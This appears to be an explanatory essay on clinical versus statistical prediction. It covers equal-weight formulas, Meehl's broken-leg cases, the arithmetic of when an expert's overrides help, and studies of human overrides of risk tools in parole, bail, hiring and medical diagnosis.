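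The advantage is much less certain for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth found an advantage of .01 for experts and .11 for novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann's first analysis gives .03 for experts, with a margin of error that includes zero, and .12 for novices. When they corrected for measurement error, using a somewhat smaller set of tasks, the advantage grew for both groups and became larger for experts (.22) than for novices (.17). Karelaia and Hogarth also warn that their figures for the models were not cross-validated.

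An expert's own model, though, is perfectly consistent but leaves out everything he knows beyond the cues. If the two predict equally well, then his extra knowledge improved his predictions about as much as his inconsistency worsened them. Some of what R_s measures as inconsistency may even reflect that knowledge, since a doctor who departs from her usual weights because a patient looks grey gets a lower R_s. A hospital that replaced her with her own model would therefore remove some of her mistakes and some of her insight.

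### Why the weights hardly matter

Burgess added up his parole points without weighting them, and Goldberg's rule only adds and subtracts. Such crude rules compete with trained professionals, and with formulas that use computer-fitted weights, because different weights usually lead to very similar predictions.

Suppose two cues on the same scale have a correlation of .5, and the best formula gives the first cue twice the weight of the second. Its predictions correlate at .98 with those of a formula that weights the cues equally. If the best formula has a validity of .60, the equal-weights formula has a validity of .59, or .57 if the cues are uncorrelated. But if someone subtracts the second cue instead of adding it, the validity falls to about .11 when the cues correlate at .5.

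Dawes and colleagues explain that equal weights work well partly because cues about people often go together. Good grades and high test scores both reflect ability and motivation, so overweighting one of them does little harm. Equal weights can even beat fitted ones on new cases, because they can't pick up chance patterns from a small sample. In *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008) quote a 1974 paper in which Dawes and Bernard Corrigan credit Meehl with the insight that, in most practical situations, adding up a few important variables will on average work better than a regression equation.

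In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020), Yu and Kuncel compared experts' judgments with formulas that used random weights but applied the same weights to every candidate. On average, the formulas predicted better. Expert knowledge can still help in choosing which cues to collect and deciding whether a high or low value of each is better, but the result suggests that the experts added little by judging how much each cue should count in each case.

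This also means that a high G need not show much insight into how the cues work. Dawes and colleagues point out that any two formulas whose weights have the same signs will tend to agree closely, so a judge can reach a high G by knowing only the direction of each cue's effect. G averaged .81 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, but the experts' average was .68, which is rather poor given how little a high G requires. G was lower in tasks with more cues, at .71 with more than three and .88 with two or three, so one likely cause is that people lose track of the cues.

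The overall severity ratings given by Einhorn's pathologists, for example, had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features predicted survival modestly well. Meehl's case readers lost useful information in the same way.

### Experts who use few cues

Studies of clinicians' judgments have found that experts use surprisingly little of the information in front of them, even though clinicians often say that they consider the whole patient. Using so little information need not be a fault. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have studied simple rules that leave out most of the cues by design, which they call fast and frugal heuristics.

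One of these, take-the-best, decides which of two things has more of some quality. It checks the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that separates the two. Katsikopoulos and colleagues give the example of guessing whether Nuremberg or Leipzig has more inhabitants. Both have a university, so that cue doesn't help. If the next-best cue is having a football team, and only Nuremberg has one, the rule picks Nuremberg without checking the remaining cues. In computer simulations, take-the-best has sometimes predicted better than regression or equal weights. Regression can't beat it when each cue deserves more weight than all the lesser cues put together.

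A team of paediatricians used the same idea to decide which children with pneumonia should get a group of antibiotics that doctors wanted to reserve for one kind of infection. Under the rule, a child gets these drugs only if the fever has lasted more than two days and the child is older than three. The rule identified 72% of the children at high risk of that infection, and a scoring system derived by regression from the same two cues identified 75%. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also describe a short series of yes-or-no questions for deciding who needs the coronary care unit. Like a regression formula, it caught nearly all the patients with heart disease, but it sent far fewer of the other patients to the unit than the formula did.

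An expert who relies on two cues may therefore be judging well, provided they are the right two and he checks them in the right order. People seem to find this hard without help. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, judges did best when all cues deserved equal weight, with an average validity of .66. They did worst, at .51, and were less consistent when each cue outweighed all the lesser ones together, even though a person could stop at the first useful cue in those tasks and lose nothing. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that clinicians may avoid such shortcuts because they have to justify their decisions, and considering everything looks more responsible.

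The facts that a short rule leaves out may also matter less than they seem to. Dawes found in 1971 that grade average alone predicted success in a graduate psychology programme better than the admissions committee did, although the committee had much more information. A simple cutoff would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee had rejected, without removing anyone it had accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but secretly included some from below it who had special strengths. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance. Some applicant above the cutoff had strengths comparable to those of each one below it. The test shows only that the cutoff agreed with the committee, not that the rejected applicants would have failed.

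### Noise and poor feedback

Much of what decides a person's future hasn't happened yet when someone makes the prediction. Whether a parolee reoffends may depend on which old friends he happens to meet in his first few days out. No formula can predict such a meeting, but a regression treats the unpredictable part as error, while a human judge tends to look for an explanation for it.

Dawes and colleagues describe an example from Pennsylvania, where interviewers assessed 1,035 prisoners for parole in 1977 and 1978. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers had rated each man's prognosis and risk of further crime, but none of their ratings correlated above .06 with any outcome. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of .22, which is still weak. The interviewers had all three facts, and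 their ratings reflected such background information to some extent, but whatever else went into the ratings evidently outweighed it.

Experts have trouble learning from their mistakes because they often don't find out whether their predictions were right. Clinical psychologists seldom hear how their clients are doing years later, and a parole board that refuses to release a man never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble. Experts can't rely on memory in place of records either, since people tend to recall their past predictions as better than they were. Explaining an outcome is also different from predicting one. A psychologist who hears that a parolee lost his job and then robbed a shop can easily connect the two. She is much less likely to hear about the men who lost their jobs and didn't rob anyone, and she needs to know about both groups to judge how much weight to give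 a lost job.

More feedback might not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth examined experiments in which people practised a task, usually over about a hundred trials. The judges improved, but there was no evidence that they improved because they learned the outcome of each case. Information about how the cues generally related to the outcome did help, and this is roughly what an actuary would know. These findings may not apply to a long career, since a hundred trials in a laboratory are very different from twenty years on a ward.

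### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht argues that once people agree to judge predictions by their average success, a statistical rule is bound to do best. This explanation is more general because it doesn't depend on how experts think.

His proof sorts people into groups with identical recorded data. Call the data x, and let q_x be the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. If everyone in the group gets the same prediction p, and S is the score for a prediction, then the group's average score is

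q_x·S(p, 1) + (1 − q_x)·S(p, 0)

where 1 means that the outcome occurred and 0 that it did not. The only fact about the people in this expression is the rate, q_x. Whatever scoring method one picks, the best prediction for the group depends on that rate and nothing else, and the best set of predictions overall is a rule that assigns each group its best prediction.

The choice of score fixes the best procedure, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". Suppose 100 prisoners have the same record, and 30 of them will violate parole. If the score is the hit rate, the best policy is to predict success for all of them and be right 70 times. Someone who picks 40 as likely violators, with no way to tell the prisoners apart, should expect to be right about 54 times. The Brier score, which Recht uses as an example, applies to probabilities. It squares the gap between the stated probability and what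 happened, so lower is better. Giving every man a 30% chance of violating produces an average of .21, while giving each 50% produces .25. If the parole board instead decides that releasing a violator is five times as bad as holding a man who would have behaved, it should predict failure for any group with a violation rate above one in six, which includes all of these men.

The proof holds, but it supports a weaker claim than his remark that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition". An expert with the same data could still match the best rule, and the proof doesn't show how much worse he will do. Researchers had to run the comparisons to find out that trained psychologists predict less accurately than a sum of five scores.

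The proof also does not show that any particular rule is good. The best rule uses the rates among the people it is predicting, which nobody knows until afterwards, so a real rule has to estimate them from earlier cases. Burgess had 3,000 men, but his 21 facts, each scored as 0 or 1, allow more than two million different records, so he could not look up the rate for each record. He added up points instead, which assumes that the facts combine as a sum, and the proof does not guarantee that they do. Recht himself stresses that data go missing and populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

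He also objects to the scoring. A prisoner or patient cares more about the effect on himself than about the average effect, and a doctor or judge may consider benefits that no score captures. That is a good reason to argue about which outcomes a parole board should count, but no reason to expect the board's intuition to predict the outcomes it does count better than a rule would.

The assumption that matters most for the person on the spot is that people with the same recorded data get the same prediction. Suppose an interviewer meets the 100 men and notices something in 20 of them that isn't in the record, and 15 of those 20 go on to violate parole. If she predicts failure for the 20 and success for the other 80, she will be right 80 times, ten more than the best possible rule that uses only the record. Under Meehl's condition that both sides get the same data, the rule would also include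 her observation and could be right 80 times too. But if the prison's form has no place for her observation, the board has to choose between her and the rule it actually has, and it can find out whether she can pick out those 20 men only by checking her past predictions.

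## What is a broken-leg case, and when does overruling the formula pay?

Some facts are so decisive that nobody would look up an expert's past record before acting on them. In Meehl's example, a sociologist wants to predict whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. A formula based on facts such as the professor's age and academic field gives a probability of .90 that he will. The sociologist then hears that the professor has just broken his leg, and anyone sensible would abandon the .90 prediction.

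The formula has no weight for broken legs because they are so rare. The sociologist's sample may not have included any, and without them he couldn't estimate how much weight a fracture should get. Psychologists came to use "broken-leg case" for any case in which a rare fact outside the formula determines the right prediction.

Grove and Meehl argue that such rare facts are important even if each one hardly affects a formula's overall accuracy, because a wrong guess still matters to the patient it concerns and there may be a great many different rare facts. If 40 of them each turned up in one case out of 2,000, about 2% of all cases would contain one.

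### The professor and the patient

In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl picked out four features that make the professor's case easy. The fracture is an objective fact that any doctor can confirm. Its effect is nearly certain, since people who have just broken a leg stay off it. The effect is also the same for all kinds of people, so the sociologist needn't ask whether introverts or chemists are different. And he can make his prediction from the fracture without relying on doubtful theory.

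Meehl contrasted the broken-leg case with that of a patient he called Jones. A formula gives a probability of .75 for an outcome, but the clinic's staff infer that Jones has a hidden problem with mother figures, and they want to predict the opposite. An X-ray can confirm a broken leg but not a hidden problem, and two psychologists may draw different conclusions from the same interview. Even if Jones has the problem, it may have little effect on the outcome, or an effect that depends on what else is true of him. The staff also need a theory of unconscious motives to get from the problem to their prediction, and many of their colleagues would reject that theory.

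Together, these doubts can be enough to favor keeping the formula's prediction. Suppose the staff are 60% sure that Jones has the problem, and think that 60% of patients who have it turn out contrary to the formula's prediction. If he doesn't have it, the formula still has a 25% chance of being wrong. The overall chance that the formula is wrong about Jones is then .6 × .6 + .4 × .25, or 46%, which is less than half, so the staff should keep its prediction. For the professor, with 99% in place of both 60% figures and a 10% chance that the formula was wrong anyway, the same calculation gives about 98%.

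Meehl advised overruling the formula with one's own judgment when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

### Checking beliefs that nobody can justify by counting

The clinician's best reply is that a belief can be rational without resting on counted frequencies. Nobody has counted how often people go to the cinema on the day they break a leg, but we are still right to expect the professor to stay at home. A juror can reasonably conclude that a butler is guilty without statistics on past cases involving butlers. On this view, the staff don't need frequencies to form a rational belief about Jones either.

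Meehl agreed that they don't need one to hold the belief, but he answered that other people can still count how often beliefs like theirs come true. Recht quotes Meehl's remark in the 1954 book that once a clinician has arrived at a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". This answer applies to tacit knowledge too, because the clinician doesn't have to explain how she reached her guess, only commit to it before the outcome is known.

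Meehl proposed testing whether clinicians are right when they confidently disagree with the formula. A clinician would write down each forecast and how sure she was of it, and a clerk would later count how often her confident disagreements were right. A clinician with a 50% chance of being right in each of these cases would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would do so about 13% of the time. A record of 20 such cases can therefore identify an outstanding judge but will usually miss a moderately good one.

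The test is necessary because a clinician's confidence alone is weak evidence that she is right. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, note that scholars of clinical judgment almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence. But an overconfident clinician's overrides can still be useful. Suppose a psychologist is 95% sure in a set of cases where she disagrees with a yes-or-no formula, and she is right in 70% of them. She is overconfident, but the formula is right in only 30% of those cases, so the clinic should listen to her. Her confidence would be useless to the clinic if her firm disagreements were right no more often than her hesitant ones.

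A clinician may also feel that the published results do not apply to her. Grove and Meehl ask her to imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. Unless she has tracked the accuracy of her own forecasts, she has no good reason to think she is one of them.

### Does a group's rate say anything about one person?

If Allport was right that we can learn nothing about a particular delinquent from his group's rate of reoffending, the clinician could skip the record-keeping. Every case would then be a broken-leg case, and she could overrule the formula whenever she liked.

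Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a patient whose doctor recommends an operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die during it, and the doctor replies that percentages don't apply to him because he is unique. Few patients would accept that. Grove and Meehl also imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette but lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The prisoner should choose the revolver with one round, even though he will pull the trigger only once and Allport could say that he, too, is certain either to live or to die.

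Dawes and colleagues make the same point with the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine. Doctors vaccinate one child at a time, so the trial would have been useless if group results didn't apply to individuals.

Allport also said that we could predict a delinquent's future perfectly if we knew all the causes at work in his life. That may be true, but the clinician doesn't know them all either, so she is estimating a probability as the formula does, even if she never puts a number on it.

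Allport's objection points to a harder problem, which is that everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Statisticians call the group one picks the reference class. Grove and Meehl use Meehl, then aged 75, as their example. An actuary estimating his chance of dying within a year would start with the rate for white men of his age. Meehl's damaged heart valve raises the figure, walking five miles a day and having quit smoking lower it, and his thickened heart wall raises it again. Each of these rates is correct for its group.

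The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has enough cases to give a stable rate. But stability is a matter of degree, so his advice doesn't single out one class. Narrowing the class also quickly leaves too few cases. Burgess's 21 facts, for example, could combine in far more ways than he had parolees.

An expert who overrides a formula is in effect moving the person into a narrower class and claiming that this class has a different rate. The professor belongs to the class of people who broke a leg today, and everyone knows roughly how many of them go out to the cinema. Jones's proposed class is patients with a hidden problem with mother figures, but the staff aren't sure he belongs in it and can only guess at its rate. Life insurers face the same choice when an examining doctor disagrees with their tables. According to Grove and Meehl, the company takes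 its facts from the doctor but follows a strong actuarial finding when her recommendation conflicts with it.

### What the comparisons reveal about overrides

Grove and Meehl argue that the studies comparing experts with formulas are also evidence about overrides. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for every patient. Their accuracy can differ only on the patients they disagree about, and exactly one of them is right about each of those patients, so the clinician does better overall only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements. Since clinicians seldom did better in the studies, they were seldom right in more than half of the disagreements.

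In Goldberg's study, for example, the average psychologist's hit rate was eight percentage points lower than the rule's. If the two disagreed on 30% of the patients, the psychologist would have been right in about 37% of those disagreements.

Grove and Meehl first conclude that clinicians' broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong, then explain why the arithmetic doesn't fully support that conclusion. A clinician may disagree with a formula only because she weighs the usual cues badly or inconsistently, and such disagreements could hide a smaller number of good overrides.

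Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula in 100 cases. In 20 of them she has spotted a rare fact, and she is right 15 times. In the other 80 she has weighed the same cues differently, and she is right 32 times. Her total of 47 correct to the formula's 53 would suggest that she should never overrule it, even though she does better than the formula when she has spotted a rare fact. If her hospital told her to ignore rare facts, she would make ten fewer correct predictions and still overrule the formula in the 80 cases where it does better.

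A clinician would do better to accept the formula's prediction by default and depart from it only for a clear exception. In 1996 Grove and Meehl thought that clinicians might beat the formula this way if they set a high threshold for overruling it, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

### How many false alarms can an expert afford?

The right threshold depends on how often the expert mistakes an ordinary case for an exception. Suppose a share b of all cases are true exceptions, which contain a decisive fact the formula lacks, and the formula's prediction is wrong in a share q of these exceptions. The expert catches a share s of the exceptions and reverses the formula's yes-or-no prediction in each. The formula's prediction had a 1 − q chance of being right, and the reversed prediction has a q chance. Each reversal therefore gains q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, correct predictions on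 average.

She also reverses a share f of the ordinary cases by mistake. The formula is right in a share p of these cases, so each reversal lowers the chance of being right from p to 1 − p, an average loss of 2p − 1. Putting the two together,

change in accuracy = b·s·(2q − 1) − (1 − b)·f·(2p − 1)

An expert who is very good at spotting exceptions might catch 90% of them (s = .9). Suppose exceptions make up 2% of her cases (b = .02), and the formula is wrong in 95% of them (q = .95) but right in 75% of ordinary cases (p = .75). The first term is .02 × .9 × .9 = .0162, and the second is .98 × f × .5, or .49f. The two are equal when f is about 3.3%, so her overrides help only if she wrongly reverses fewer than about one in 30 ordinary cases.

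If she reverses the formula's prediction in 10% of ordinary cases, accuracy falls by about 3.3 percentage points. In 1,000 cases, she catches 18 of the 20 broken-leg cases, which adds about 16 correct predictions. But she also reverses 98 of the 980 ordinary cases, for a net loss of 49 correct predictions. The formula alone would have been right about 736 times, compared with about 703 after her changes.

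The limit on f depends on how common exceptions are and how good the formula is. Her skill at spotting exceptions is the same throughout the table.

| Share of true exceptions | Formula right in 60% of ordinary cases | Right in 75% | Right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 5.3% |

An expert can tolerate far more false alarms when the formula is only a little better than a coin toss. The same applies to different predictions from one formula. If a false alarm leads her to reverse a prediction that had a 55% chance of being right, her chance of being right drops by 10 percentage points, to 45%. If the prediction had a 90% chance, the drop is 80 points, to 10%. She should therefore want stronger evidence before overriding a confident prediction than a doubtful one.

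The derivation assumes that the ordinary cases she reverses are typical ones. If her false alarms tend to fall on cases the formula would have got wrong, she loses less. For yes-or-no predictions, a hospital that has kept records doesn't need this assumption or estimates of b, s, q and f. It can check whether more than half of her overrides were right, which is enough to tell whether they improved on the formula. At the break-even point in the example, she makes about 50 overrides in 1,000 cases. Only 18 of them concern true exceptions, but about 25 are right, because the formula was also wrong in some of the ordinary cases she reversed.

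Without such records, she will probably overestimate how well she is doing. Grove and Meehl say that clinicians dwell on the formula's mistakes that they could have prevented, and overlook the mistakes that habitually overriding it would introduce. In the example with f at 10%, the about 17 exceptions she rescued would each make a good story, so she would remember them much more easily than the roughly 74 ordinary cases in which she overruled a correct prediction. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from experiments that people typically make the wrong decisions about when and how to depart from an algorithm.

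If an expert cites the same fact in dozens of overrides, the fact should no longer be treated as an exception. Someone can count what happened in those cases and, as Dawes and colleagues recommend, add the fact to the formula.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose a hospital ward uses a formula to predict which patients will get worse overnight, and the staff consider a missed case five times as bad as an unnecessary call to the doctor. A nurse who calls the doctor about patients the formula classed as stable breaks even if one in six of them gets worse, as in the earlier parole example, rather than one in two. To justify cancelling a call that the formula recommends, she has to be right at least five times in six.

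In general, if missing a case is K times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth overriding the formula towards caution when the chance of trouble is above 1/(K + 1), and away from caution only when the chance is below that.

The nurse's limit on false alarms also depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that 2% of the patients the formula classes as stable are true exceptions, and that she catches 90% of them. The formula is wrong about 95% of the exceptions and right about 95% of the ordinary patients. If both errors were equally bad, she could wrongly call the doctor for at most 1.8% of the ordinary patients before her calls did more harm than good. If a missed case counts five times as much as a needless call, calling about an exception gains .95 × 5 − .05, or 4.70 on average, and calling about an ordinary patient loses .95 − .05 × 5, or .70. Her limit rises to about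 12%. If she instead cancelled calls for patients the formula had flagged, the same figures would put her limit at about 0.3%. The ward could reasonably let her call a doctor on a hunch but require a broken-leg kind of fact before she cancels a call.

But the ward should allow for the seriousness of a mistake by lowering the formula's cutoff to a risk of one in six, not by overriding the formula. To justify an override, the nurse then needs to have noticed something about this patient that puts his risk above the formula's figure. Similarly, if a parole board member keeps a man in prison only because a mistake would be terrible, that reason applies to every prisoner with the same score, so the board can account for it by moving the cutoff.

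## What happens when experts may overrule the formula?

Once a ward or a parole board has set its cutoff correctly, the person on the spot can improve on the rule only by spotting exceptions. The break-even formula allows her few false alarms, but it can't establish whether real experts stay within that limit. Psychologists began to test this in the 1960s by giving clinicians a rule's result and still letting them make the diagnosis. Since then, researchers have followed up tens of thousands of real overrides.

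### Shown the answer and free to ignore it

In the early tests, Goldberg and his colleague Leonard Rorer gave judges each patient's MMPI profile along with the result of Goldberg's rule for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis. Every judge would have done better by always following the rule.

Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, asked clinicians to detect progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A rule built on earlier cases classified about 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same scores, inexperienced clinicians were right 63% of the time and experienced ones 58%. When clinicians also saw the rule's result, the inexperienced group reached 68% and the experienced group 75%. Seeing the result helped both groups, but both would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. In every 100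 cases, the experienced group's bad overrides outnumbered its good ones by about eight.

The clinicians in these experiments saw only the scores that the rule used, so they had no way to spot a broken-leg exception. Overriding the rule could only mean weighing the same cues differently.

In a study that Dawes and colleagues describe, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award from the years 1940 to 1961. Participants were told, truthfully, that the candidate whose team had finished higher in the league won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 right answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than that, and the experts did worse, even though they were more likely to remember who had actually won. The experts also reported using the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues admit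 that researchers had tried this in only a few contexts.

### Offenders' risk levels

Probation and parole agencies offer much bigger samples, and their officers meet the people they assess. In the US federal system, a probation officer uses the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score each person on 15 risk factors. The total puts the person at one of four levels, which determines how closely the officer supervises them. The officer may override the level with a supervisor's approval, but must give a full justification unless a standing policy covers the case.

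*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, nearly always to raise it. Among the people with overrides, the original levels predicted new arrests within two years with an AUC of .67. The adjusted levels had an AUC of .56, not far above the .50 expected from guessing.

Much of that drop comes from a policy of overriding the formula for people convicted of sex offences. They accounted for almost half the overrides, and officers moved 93% of them to the top level. The new levels therefore barely distinguished between them, and the AUC for this group fell to .51. The policy's supporters doubted that a general tool could predict sexual offending, but Cohen and colleagues counted arrests of every kind. The 13,228 overrides that officers made at their own discretion are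 a fairer test of judgment, and for those the AUC fell from .67 to .63.

That is still a loss, though a smaller one. At their own discretion, officers moved two groups with quite different rates of new arrest into the top level. About 29% of the roughly 1,800 people they moved up from the level just below had a new arrest, compared with only about 16% (calculated from the published rates) of the roughly 2,300 people the tool had placed lower still.

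Canadian researchers have studied overrides of a different family of tools, the Level of Service inventories. The largest study in the table is Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo's *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (2012). Cohen and colleagues summarise it along with smaller studies by Schmidt and colleagues and by Guay and Parent.

| Study | Group | People | Share overridden |
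|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | Adults, sex offences | 1,905 | 35.1% |
| Wormith and colleagues | Adults, other offences | 24,245 | 15.1% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Youths, sex offences | 204 | 74% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Youths, other offences | 184 | 41.6% |
| Guay and Parent | Adults on probation or released from custody | 3,646 | 6.5% |

Prediction got worse in all three studies. Some of the override rates are far too high to be explained by broken-leg cases, which are rare by definition. Officers who override the tool for three youths in four are mostly deciding by some other method.

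Other studies also found that overrides tended to reduce accuracy. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found overrides in 15.4% of cases, 94.1% of which raised the risk level, and prediction was generally worse afterwards. Rocque, in *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*, reports a significant loss of accuracy among 650 people released from Minnesota prisons in 2012 after sex offences. The mildest result comes from McCafferty's study of 11,008 young people in Ohio. Staff overrode 7% of the scores, and the accuracy of the risk levels fell by too little to rule out chance.

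### Did the override change the outcome?

All these corrections studies share a weakness. An upward override brings closer supervision, which may prevent the crime the officer expected. Suppose the average risk at one level is 20%, and officers pick out people at that level whose risk is 30%. If extra supervision then cuts their risk to 20%, the officers have judged well, but the record will look as if they had chosen at random. An earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original level. This could mean either that the officers knew nothing extra, or that they did and their supervision worked.

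Cohen and colleagues reject the second explanation for an invalid reason, that the overall arrest rate of the people with overrides is 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. Both rates are calculated from the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal even if supervision had prevented hundreds of crimes.

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) tried to measure how overrides affect later arrests. Georgia's parole agency gives each parolee a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. They studied 8,352 parolees with scores near the boundaries between levels and relied on the random assignment of parole officers, which should give strict and lenient officers similar parolees on average. A difference in later arrests should then come from the officers. They found that overriding upward reduced arrests over three years,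 while overriding downward had no significant effect.

In the raw figures, 55% of the parolees whom officers moved up had a new arrest, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the recommendation. This is a reason to doubt that the lower arrest rates in the federal data show bad prediction, but it isn't evidence that the officers predicted well, because supervision might have helped anyone they had chosen. A strict officer may also treat all her parolees differently, not only those she moves up, and the method would count that difference as an effect of her overrides.

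The Georgia data hint at what the officers were reacting to. Parolees who got a stricter level than recommended had served an average of 2.49 years in prison, against 1.66 for those whose officers followed the recommendation, and had more past arrests for violence. The algorithm already uses both facts, so the officers were at least partly giving more weight to cues that the score contained. They may have had a reason, since an officer who cares most about violent crime should weigh violence more heavily than a tool that predicts arrests of any kind. But in that case, the agency ought to change what the tool predicts.

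### Outcomes that nobody sees

Everyone on parole or probation is out of custody, so researchers can see who gets arrested. Hiring and bail decisions are harder to study, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job or whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study also determines which cases have a recorded outcome (a "label").

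Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for 100 defendants. A judge releases 20 of them because they strike her as reliable, and two of the 20 miss their court date. If 40 of the 100 would have missed court if released, she is very good at judging who is reliable. If only ten would have, the algorithm was too harsh and she did no better than choosing at random. We can't observe which is true, because the 80 defendants in jail had no chance to miss court.

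*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compares managers instead of applicants. It covers 15 firms that had begun to use a job test for low-skilled service work. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned from the test whether an applicant fell in the highest, middle or lowest group. The firms encouraged managers to consider the result but let them hire whom they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it.

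A manager makes an exception when he hires one applicant while a higher-scoring one is available. Hoffman and colleagues found that, given similar pools of applicants, managers who appeared to overrule the test more often hired workers who left sooner on average. If managers made exceptions because they knew something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as those of managers who made fewer exceptions. The comparison doesn't require guessing how the rejected applicants would have done, but it depends on the pools being similar, and it measures how long people stayed, not how well they worked. A manager might knowingly hire an excellent worker who will leave soon, but that explanation is less likely here because these managers' main duty was to fill vacancies.

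*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around the problem more neatly for bail decisions. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800 of another 1,000. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 900, whose behaviour after release is on record, and remove the 100 that an algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 800 with those of the strict judge's 800.

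The algorithm chose better than the judges. In a simulation of the whole system, it could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had not seen this algorithm, so they weren't overruling it. They did see the defendants in person, but whatever they learned from that did not make up for their mistakes. A model of the judges' own release decisions also chose better than the judges, just as Goldberg's models had improved on his psychologists.

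Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They too used the near-random assignment of cases, this time to estimate how many of a judge's jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released. When judges overrode the recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant private information and overreact less to striking events.

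This is the best evidence that some experts should be allowed to overrule a formula. It also shows how harmful it would be to let everyone do so in order to benefit from the few who do it well. A court that wanted only the good overrides would have to identify the good judges and keep checking that they stayed good, since the best of Goldberg's psychologists changed from one hospital to the next.

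In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results more favourable to judges. The judge received a risk score for some defendants, chosen at random, and not for others. The score could affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so the researchers could work out the difference in errors between the two groups even though some outcomes were unobserved. The score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Always following its recommendation would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, with or without the score, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

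The judge's overrides in Dane County probably helped. The algorithm there was a short points score based on age and criminal record, much weaker than the one Kleinberg and colleagues built from New York's records. When a formula is weak, an expert can override it wrongly more often and still improve the results overall. The researchers could calculate only a range of possible error rates for the algorithm deciding alone, so the size of the judge's advantage is uncertain.

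Judges may also overrule a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia after courts introduced risk scores. They compared outcomes for defendants generally, so they didn't have to guess what would have happened without each override. Sentences moved with the scores, but there was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Judges would have known this without a score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame. That leniency looks like an error when a study measures only reoffending.

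### Doctors with a rule at hand

In medicine, researchers can often randomise who gets the formula. In *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic...* (2017), Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues found 27 trials that randomly assigned patients, doctors or whole hospitals to care with or without a diagnostic rule. In most of these trials, doctors could ignore the rule's advice.

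Giving doctors a rule often helped. Across five trials on sore throats, doctors with a rule prescribed about 14% fewer antibiotics, and in one of those trials symptoms typically cleared up in four days instead of five. In a trial on chest pain, a pathway based on a score and blood tests let the hospital safely send more patients home within six hours. A Canadian rule for neck injuries reduced imaging without missing any, but a similar rule for head injuries did not reduce scans. Five trials on appendicitis found fewer unnecessary operations with a rule, but the difference could have been due to chance.

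These trials compare a rule that doctors may overrule with no rule. To find out whether overruling helps, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if doctors had always followed the rule, and they did this for only three of the trials. In one, a score for feverish children had no effect on how many got antibiotics, with 41% getting them with the score and 42% without it. If doctors had always followed the score, the rate would have been 31%. The score looked useless because doctors overruled it so often. But the lower rate would be an improvement only if the children who went without antibiotics didn't need them.

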